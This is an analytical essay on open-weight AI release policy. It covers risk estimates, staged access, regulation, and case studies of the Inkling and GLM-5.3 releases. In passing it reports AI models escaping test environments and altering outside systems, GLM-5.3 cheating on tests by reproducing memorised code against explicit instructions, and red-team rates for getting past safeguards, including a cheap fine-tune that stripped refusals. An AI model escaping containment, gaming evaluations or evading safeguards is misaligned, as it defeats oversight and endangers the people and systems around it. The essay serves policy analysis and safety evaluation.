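The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and the alliance wants strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation. Nvidia and Anthropic therefore disagree less than their argument suggested. Neither wants a ban and both want testing, but they differ mainly on what to assume before the test results are in.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that making such models openly available would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had these abilities. He values this loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are as large.

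He still thinks openness is probably better on balance. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both might lower the chance of an AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%. But he doesn't campaign for release, because it would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and operate independently. He wrote this soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so anyone citing the essay in favour of releasing a newer model should first check whether that model has reached either threshold.

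### Small chances of enormous harm

Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which a great many people die. He starts from the roughly 30 million deaths caused by COVID-19 and supposes that open models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a much worse pandemic.

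Ten years without an extra pandemic would be almost no evidence against him, though supporters of open weights could cite them as a clean record. Even at 0.33% a year, there is about a 97% chance that a decade would pass without one.

The supposed benefit is even harder to check. Greenblatt expects AI to kill about 20% of humanity, or roughly 1.6 billion people, averaging over good and bad outcomes. To make up for 100,000 deaths a year, open weights need to reduce that figure by only one part in 16,000 for each year they are available. Nobody could measure so small an effect, and it could just as well go the other way, since Greenblatt himself says open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable. If they raised the figure by one part in 16,000 instead, the expected deaths from open weights would double to 200,000 a year.

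His estimate also covers all open models at this level together. Once one is public, another adds less harm and less safety research.

For such a model, a limit and a comparison lead to opposite conclusions. Raman and colleagues would keep its weights private because of what it could do. Greenblatt's comparison favours release, but only because he sets an enormous speculative benefit against a large speculative harm. Nvidia's letter and its announcement of the alliance don't discuss biological weapons, so they don't address the case that most worries Amodei and Greenblatt.

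### Attack and defence

Nvidia's best evidence is the breach at Hugging Face, where GLM-5.2 did work that closed models had refused. According to Nvidia, Hugging Face used the model to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* presents opposing views on whether open models generally help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

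Both could be right about different victims. A large technology company can deploy a new defence within hours, while a hospital may depend on a supplier that issues fixes twice a year. Whether a release helps or harms will therefore depend heavily on how many of the likely targets are slow to adopt defences, an aspect of resilience that tests of the model cannot measure.

Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than software attacks. Amodei worries that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A company can copy a software fix to every computer, but manufacturers have to make each dose of a vaccine, and people have to be persuaded to take it. So we can infer fairly little about pathogens from the experience with open-source software that Nvidia's letter relies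 on.

Governments could change this balance. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the danger from amateurs, though not the danger from models that help experts design new weapons. He also guesses that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by half or two thirds. If he is right about screening, funding it might do more good than arguing over a single release.

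Nvidia also argues that safety depends more on the whole system around a model, including permissions, guardrails and logs, than on whether the weights are open. That is true for a company protecting its own AI agents, but an attacker builds a system without those controls. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* adds that several small models working together have often outperformed larger ones. This helps both defenders and attackers with small budgets.

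### Concentration of power

Closed weights can lead to a different kind of disaster, in which a few companies or governments control technology that everyone else depends on. Nvidia's letter treats this mainly as a problem of competition and reliability. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but he fears the concentration of power in authoritarian states. He doesn't expect a decision about open weights to prevent that, because a state can train a model in secret regardless of what private companies publish. Greenblatt thinks greater public awareness of AI might make it harder for someone to use AI to seize power.

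An assessor who takes a small chance of a pandemic seriously should also take seriously a small chance of lasting domination. But one release will usually change the chance of domination very little, particularly if other good open models exist. The risk of domination therefore supports having some capable open models, but it is a much weaker reason to release another.

All the companies involved have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of rules that protect the largest companies. Nvidia sells chips to the many companies that run open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the letter. OpenAI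 signed it within days of the headline that it had united with Anthropic against open models, which suggests that whether a company signed is not a reliable sign of what it believes about the risks.

### Who may accept the risk

A pandemic would kill people who never used the model and had no say in its release. The expected-value calculation leaves this out, because it adds one person's savings to another person's death. Greenblatt calls the release of such a model a "unilateral and aggressive action" by the company unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly, makes the decision.

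Raman and colleagues likewise want governments, researchers and affected communities to help set the limits. Amodei's mandatory tests would take part of the decision away from developers. Tse and colleagues, like Meta, leave most of the decision to the developer, based on its own tolerance for risk. In its letter, Nvidia mainly asks governments not to restrict open models too soon.

Supporters of release can fairly object that withholding a model also affects people who had no say, such as patients whose hospital can't use anything else. But those patients keep the care they already had and may still get the model later, while nobody can reverse a death or a release.

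A workable rule is to let developers decide for themselves whether to release a model if someone could compensate the victims of the worst plausible result, such as a wave of scams that courts and insurers could deal with. The developer would then be responsible for the consequences. Companies routinely impose small risks on strangers by selling cars and ladders, and calling a citizens' assembly for every model that drafts emails would be impractical. But if the worst plausible result is millions of deaths, a public authority should decide, because no developer could compensate for them.

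## Choosing how and when to widen access

Whoever makes the decision usually has several options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. Each option trades some control over the model for some of the benefits of openness.

### The options between closed and open

| Option | Benefits it delivers | Controls the developer keeps | Chance that the weights leak |
|---|---|---|---|
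| Internal use | The developer's own research and products | All of them | Low with good security, but never zero |
| Vetted testers | Independent evidence about safety; early warning for some defenders | Contracts, logs, withdrawal | Low if testers use the developer's servers; higher for each copy that leaves |
| Monitored hosted access | Most everyday uses | Filters, logs, account bans, repair, withdrawal | Low, though customers can train imitations |
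| Hosted fine-tuning | Adaptation to a language or trade | The same, plus checks on training examples | Low, with the same weakness |
| Gated download | Private records and study of the internals, for approved users | A contract and the choice of recipients | High with many recipients |
| Smaller or less capable version | Many local uses and much research | None over the published version; all over the stronger one | Low for the stronger version |
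| Full weights | All of the above, plus price competition and national independence | None over copies; the developer can publish warnings and repairs | Does not apply, because the weights are public |

The last column is a judgement based mainly on how many people and machines hold a copy.

A model can do harm during internal use, before the public has any access to it. The breach at Hugging Face, for example, began when two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Vetted testing can also go wrong. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because the testing company had misconfigured its setup, and that the model then altered another company's internal systems.

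Vetted testers often include governments. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all had testing agreements with CAISI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before the public can use them.

Hosted access protects the weights but doesn't prevent distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts in October 2026. Anthropic responded by blocking users from editing a conversation's history, since those edits had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

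A gated download is the least stable option because the developer depends on every recipient's security. If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 20 recipients and 63% with 200. A leak has much the same effect as full release, except that nobody has prepared for it. A developer should therefore offer a gated download only if it could accept full release, or if it has very few recipients and trusts their security.

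A smaller version also needs its own tests, because size is a poor guide to ability. *Recommendations*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth as many parameters.

Developers can combine these options, for example by hosting their strongest model and publishing a weaker one. However, they should not treat hosted access as a trial run for publishing the same weights. Over months of hosting, they can learn what customers want and what abusers try while the filters and accounts are working, but this can't replace worst-case tests.

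### Writing conditions for the next stage

For each step, the developer should write down what evidence it needs, who will supply it, by what date, and what would stop the release. The example below concerns a hypothetical model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software.

| | From vetted testers to hosted access | From hosted access to full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The filter stops at least 95% of test attacks, including reworded ones | After modification, the model succeeds in at most 3 more attempts per 100 than the best existing open-weight model, modified with equal effort |
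| From whom | An outside security company | Two outside teams that choose their own methods and may publish their conclusions |
| By what date | March 1 | June 1 |
| What stops the release | The model reaches any system outside the test | The plausible range extends above 3, or the main hospital software suppliers haven't fixed the flaws the model found |
| If the evidence is late | Access stays with the testers | The weights stay private, and the developer publishes a new date with reasons |

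The last row prevents a common failure, in which a tester falls behind, the launch date stays fixed, and the developer releases the model without the evidence it asked for. But a company that wants to keep its weights private for commercial reasons could extend the tests indefinitely and call it caution, so it should have to explain each extension.

A condition is useful only if the model could fail it. Before testing starts, the people in charge should be able to describe a plausible result that would make them hold the model back. They should also publish the thresholds, or give them to an outsider who can later confirm that nobody changed them. OpenAI did not publish its thresholds for gpt-oss, so outsiders could not check its conclusion.

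Developers also need to learn of problems before they widen access. MacCarthy notes that Meta disclosed the Muse Spark incident on August 5, almost four weeks after it opened the model to outside programmers. Regardless of when Meta learned of the incident, a contract requiring testers to report serious incidents within two days would make such a gap less likely.

### What a delay is worth

A developer learns little just by waiting. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance that its model has a dangerous flaw it has missed. If such a flaw would have a 10% chance of coming to light on its own within three months, waiting that long and hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to 1.8%. If the developer spends the three months on tests that would catch 75% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the estimate to 0.5%.

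Long delays also harm defenders. In another invented example, publishing a model would let defenders fix 40 flaws a month that criminals would otherwise have exploited, but would let criminals exploit 25 others. Publishing immediately would reduce the number of exploited flaws by 45 over three months, while a three-month delay with no early access would prevent none. If the developer instead gave half of the defenders early access during the delay, they would fix 60 flaws, and the model would not help criminals in that time.

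Early access for defenders can be better than either immediate release or plain waiting. But it tends to favour large companies, which know how to apply and have staff to use the model, while a small hospital may have to wait for its supplier. The advantage also disappears if a rival publishes an equally capable model during the delay, because criminals then have that model while most defenders still don't have access to the first. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The benefit of such a short delay depends almost entirely on what defenders can do in that time.

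### The tiers of the Centre for Future Generations

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a general version of staged access under which most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. The think tank compares this to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

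*Beyond the Binary* recommends that public AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. It also recommends safety cases, in which a developer states exactly what it claims about a model's safety and gives its evidence and reasoning. Tse and colleagues' zones also reserve some models for approved users, but they leave more of the judgement to the developer.

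The case for common thresholds is strong, because when one developer adopts strict tiers and its rivals don't, attackers can use the rivals' models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) recounts that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests in July 2025. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

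The comparison with medical databases is less convincing. A leak from the UK Biobank mainly harms the people whose records are in it, and most thieves would have little use for the data, whereas a leaked model could be useful to anyone with enough computing power. The sandbox avoids this problem and would be better for researchers who don't need their own copy. The proposal also doesn't give numerical thresholds or dates, so developers would have to set their own conditions for each stage. An approval system for credentialed researchers could leave out hospitals and security teams, which may need access most urgently.

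*Beyond the Binary* suggests that developers committed to openness should pay to run these systems and help people use existing open models. For a developer with a dangerous new model, improving the tools around an older one might well bring much of the benefit of releasing the new one.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of many open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, developers must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

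This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it plans to publish the weights. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026. These duties don't forbid publishing weights, but a developer that can't reduce the risk after release must do so beforehand.

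A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, and encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and warnings to companies that use the model.

The United States relies mainly on voluntary review at the federal level. A June 2026 executive order set up a process for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the government gets access for up to 30 days before trusted partners do, and uses classified tests of cyber skills to decide which models the process covers. Under its terms, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

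The framework that followed in August covers only closed models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework also limits employees' access during the review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The White House decided not to publish the text. Mitchell reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. Industry lobbying continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

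Under the exclusion, open models get less scrutiny than closed ones, even though a developer can't reverse the release of weights. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to test Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta planned to publish, less rigorously than the closed 1.1. Defenders of the exclusion reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models. They can, but it is much harder to do so unnoticed with a closed model. A better answer is that reviewers can measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed, so the review needn't depend on refusals.

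A voluntary American framework also has little influence over Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the consultant Joseph Hoefer as saying it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, so testing can happen outside the framework.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

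China has not settled its position on open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. A developer that justifies a release by predicting an equally strong Chinese open-weight model within months should allow for the chance that Beijing blocks that model's release.

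### The limits of export controls

A government can use export controls to stop a company from sending sensitive technology abroad, but only while the company still controls it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The order was disruptive, but it did cut off access, which it couldn't have done for people who had their own copies if Anthropic had published the weights.

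In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models but did not restrict open weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the requirement covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, except those that needed no more training than it would take to match the best open model. Each stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

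Controlling open weights directly would mean checking who downloads them. Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Licensing could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

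Governments can still regulate the things people need in order to use a downloaded model. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). MacCarthy writes that a ban on a dangerous model could apply to sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

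A ban on published weights would keep many people from using a model, because they would not look for an illegal copy. Critics argue that it would mainly stop honest companies, since the weights spread around the world in minutes, and it probably would not stop skilled groups with their own hardware. But a model that needs a dozen expensive chips is hard to run without a data centre, so controls on hosts and computing power will work better for very large models than for small ones.

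### What a developer can still do after release

After release, a developer can still track some modified copies of its model. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after its release. A developer could not test them all thoroughly, but it could list the versions that name its model as their source, then test the most popular ones and any that advertise skill in a dangerous subject.

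Before release, the developer should agree with the main hosting sites on contacts and procedures for dealing with harmful versions, because finding the right person during an emergency wastes time. These sites can also help protect users from sabotaged models. *Beyond the Binary* describes Guardian, a tool that scans models for hidden backdoors and other technical flaws. Its integration with Hugging Face has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models, but scanning a model can't reveal how a downloader plans to use it.

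The developer should also give people an easy way to report incidents. A useful report identifies the model version, records whether someone had removed the safeguards, and explains what the model contributed that other tools would not have. Without that explanation, the developer might blame the release for every crime in which somebody used the model.

Warnings help defenders most when they come before the weights are released. A developer whose model finds a flaw in hospital software can tell the supplier privately and give it time to fix the flaw. If modified copies later prove more dangerous than expected, the developer can tell hospitals which attacks to prepare for. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to exchange information regularly with bodies that deal with chemical weapons, cyberattacks and other threats, so that each learns early what the other has seen.

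Developers should then use the findings in their next decision. The developer whose modified model scored 52% on a test of dangerous capabilities expected it to reach 62% within a year of release. If the best public modification reaches 70%, the developer has underestimated the gain by 8 points. Suppose its next model scores 45% and the danger level is 60%. The model would pass at 55% with the old allowance of 10 points, but fail at 63% with the observed gain of 18.

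### NTIA's proposal to watch leading indicators

In 2024, NTIA proposed that the US government do something similar for the whole field. It found too little evidence either to restrict open weights then or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act when the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. For each risk, officials would choose leading indicators (early signs of what open models will soon be able to do), a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

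The main leading indicator was what closed models could do, since open models tend to catch up. NTIA called the time this takes the "policymaking runway". NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* cited one group's estimate of about 18 months and a company's estimate of six months to a year. UK AISI's 2026 estimate for cyber skills was four to seven months. The methods differ too much to show a precise trend, but a government that planned on 18 months would have been badly late. NTIA also warned that, without better monitoring, the evidence for a restriction might appear only after the dangerous models had been released.

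The government did not adopt the proposal as a whole. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official US Should Export Not Ban OpenWeight AI Models* (2025) reports that in August, White House official Michael Kratsios said America needed to offer the best open models for innovators and for export. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 supply some of the evidence NTIA wanted. But NTIA also wanted thresholds and prepared responses, and because the 2026 framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government has any for open models.

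A developer can use the same idea without waiting for a government. If a closed model with similar capabilities has been available for several months, its developer's abuse reports and the experience of defenders offer some early evidence. This evidence will understate the danger of open weights, because the closed model had filters and account bans.

### The written release decision

A good record lets someone who disagrees find the exact estimate they dispute. The developer should write it before the release and publish as much as it safely can, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It should contain:

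1. The exact version and components for release, and the reason for withholding each of the others.
2. The more restricted options that the developer considered, with the benefits each would have lost.
3. The baseline for each threat, its date, and any forecast about rival models.
4. The worst-case tests, including who ran them, what attacker they represented, how much they spent and whether scores were still rising when they stopped.
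5. The safeguards that survive release and the range of residual risk, with the chance that each safeguard fails over time.
6. The marginal benefits, who gets them, and how much of each would be available anyway.
7. The rule for weighing risks against benefits, any absolute limits, and the total risk as well as the increase.
8. The legal duties that apply in each major market, and how the developer has met them.
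9. The conditions for each stage, the results, and an explanation of any condition that the developer changed or waived.
10. The names of the people who decided, their financial interest in the outcome, and any written objections from staff or outside reviewers.
11. The plan for monitoring and warnings, including contacts at hosting sites and a budget for at least a year.
12. Predictions that people can check, such as how capable the best modified copy will be in six months, with a date for comparing them with what happened.

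## Two release decisions of 2026: Inkling and GLM-5.3

In the summer of 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, each assessed a new model and then published its weights. Thinking Machines concluded that its model, Inkling, was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. Z.ai faced a harder decision because its model, GLM-5.3, was exceptionally good at attacking software. It briefly withheld the weights before publishing them, and was then drawn into an argument about whether it should have released them.

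### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on July 31, 2026, sets out two questions for any release. The first is whether the model is safe, which covers what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The second is whether the ecosystem is ready, meaning whether the defences around the model can cope with it. These defences include organisations that patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and research that turns AI models into defensive tools.

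On the second question, the company points out that defenders need capable models to build those defences, but each time access widens, more people who could misuse the models get it too. It therefore proposes to widen access in stages and choose at each stage "the most open option the evidence supports". A model that is too risky to publish today might become publishable once defences improve. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

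Neither Inkling nor its companion model, Inkling-Small, was among the most capable models, so the company's decision depended mainly on whether their weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company didn't treat a reassuring answer as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its accessibility, or the ease of customising it could make harmful skills easier to use. For example, an unskilled scammer can get much more out of a model that accepts recorded speech than out of one that has the same test scores but doesn't accept it.

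The company tested the models itself, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and ran a fine-tuning study.

| Test | Who ran it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fields | Thinking Machines | Knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to use it in realistic settings |
| Broad misuse | Thinking Machines | Direct requests for harmful content, and behaviour when the model uses tools |
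| Images, sound and text | Thinking Machines | Harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages |
| General misuse | Scale AI | Breaches of the company's written rules for the model's behaviour |
| Vulnerable users | Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| Dangerous skills | FAR.AI | The most the model could do in weapons-related fields and hacking |
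| Loss of control | Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and recognising when it is being tested |
| Fine-tuning study | Thinking Machines | Worst-case capabilities after further training |

Handshake AI's work is about ordinary users who will run the model without changing it, so it tests the weights as released. The fine-tuning study is about attackers who will retrain the model first. The harmless look-alikes catch excessive refusal, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful prompts but be useless.

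Thinking Machines Lab reports that both models' results on its internal tests were in line with those of other open-weight models, and it based its conclusion on all three kinds of testing. The fine-tuning study follows OpenAI's example with gpt-oss and has the same limitation. If the other open-weight models didn't get the same further training, the comparison probably overstates what Inkling adds.

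The question about the ecosystem mattered little in this decision, because society's readiness for a model doesn't matter much if the model adds no material risk. The question would become important for a model that clearly surpassed the others, and Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't fully worked out how to handle such models. For instance, it is interested in whether careful selection of training data could keep dangerous skills out of an otherwise capable model, but it calls this an active research question, not an established solution.

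The company argues for open weights in general, saying that they let many people develop AI and let people inspect and revise the choices that went into a model. Comparable models are already available, so Inkling's marginal benefit has to come from how it differs from them, perhaps in its handling of sound and images, or in its American origin, which matters to customers who are wary of Chinese models.

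### GLM-5.3 from launch to publication

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Axios reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. That is hard to reconcile with "emergent", which suggests that the skill appeared unexpectedly. A developer that deliberately trains a dangerous skill has made part of the release decision months before anyone discusses the weights.

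eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes all of the newer model's gains to further training. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on June 16, scored 24% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome. Two months later, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Tests of GLM-5.2 therefore far understated what a team with Z.ai's skill, data and computing power could train it to do. OpenAI found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but that result evidently doesn't carry over to every model or training budget.

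Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored close to the best closed models on some tests and well behind them on others. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 security tasks, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Baptista and Chen, Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. They add that in a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The four extra hours helped Mythos 5 more, which fits the pattern of open models falling behind on long tasks.

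Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, vetted security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

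Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days ahead of schedule, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on an Italian technology site that took the date from Hugging Face. The delay was therefore 11 days. Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a multimodal version it had first offered anonymously as Ox Alpha.

Eleven days is enough to find obvious faults and warn some software suppliers, but much too short for a hospital that gets updates twice a year. Z.ai's announced plan also included only a date and some tasks to finish, with no result that would have stopped the release. Publishing early is fine if the tests finish early, but an outsider can't tell whether they did or the company was in a hurry.

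Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme, which KrASIA describes as an initial limit. Z.ai can enforce this restriction on its own servers but not on downloaded copies, so once the weights are published, the programme can restrict only capabilities that those weights lack.

### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI as finding it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. CAISI also put the model about four months behind the American frontier.

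Fasano and colleagues published their own report for Anthropic on September 29. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the hosting company Donweb, collects its main figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, did so in 56. Those are success rates of 12% and 14%, and with this many attempts a gap of that size could easily be chance. (The figures are lower than Z.ai's 54.4% presumably because the benchmark score also gives credit for partial progress.)

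On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In another trial, an expert spent less than an hour of one day supervising GLM-5.3, which found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

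The right comparison for marginal risk is the best existing open-weight model, not Mythos Preview, which criminals couldn't get. That model was probably Kimi K3, which never completed the most serious attack when CAISI ran it through ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 completed it in about one attempt in eight. The testers used different set-ups, so the exact gap is uncertain, but GLM-5.3 clearly did better. A developer that had set the limit suggested earlier, of at most 3 more successes per 100 attempts than the best existing open-weight model, would have had to keep GLM-5.3's weights private.

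Using three simple methods, Anthropic's team got past the safeguards in 64%, 92% and 100% of simulated tests. The 100% figure, unsurprisingly, came from a modified copy of the weights. The team made that copy in one attempt with about $4,400 of computing, and the copy lost almost no ability. According to Anthropic, other developers had published similar copies within days of the release, so an attacker wouldn't need to spend the $4,400.

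The 64% figure is better evidence of how well Z.ai prepared, because the method behind it required no change to the weights. Z.ai could have looked for such a weakness during the delay, which it had said it would use to strengthen the safeguards. But Blanco notes, citing The Decoder, that the simulation ran no code, so the rates measure how often the model complied, not how often an attack would have worked.

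Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its report supports its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. Anthropic also chose which attacks to try on its own product, Claude. It is useful to know that none of them worked, but a rival's researchers might have chosen others. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) sensibly presents the findings as the company's claims. Z.ai also has a lot of money at stake. Its shares rose by more than 2,000% between their listing in January and late June, while GLM-5.2 was attracting attention.

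Other testers broadly support the finding about capability. The security firm Irregular tested the officially released weights on 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

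Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a real flaw that was already in the original. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to.

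This also matters for Z.ai's scores. According to the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai blocked most internet access during CyberGym and removed records of how the code had changed, to stop the model from cheating. Neither precaution removes what the model remembers from training. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so a ranking of models may be more reliable than any single score. The disobedience is also a risk for a company that gives GLM-5.3 access to its systems and expects it to stay within limits.

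### Z.ai's case for defenders

The argument for publishing GLM-5.3 is that software maintainers need it as much as attackers do. Z.ai and its partners used the model to scan real software and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), 1,097 of them were of medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

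Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that the model could help companies because it makes such scanning cheaper. Despite their criticism, Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's capabilities can also benefit defenders.

Most of these benefits didn't depend on publishing the weights. Z.ai's team had found the flaws by launch day, when only selected partners could use the model. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, whose weights nobody outside the company could download.

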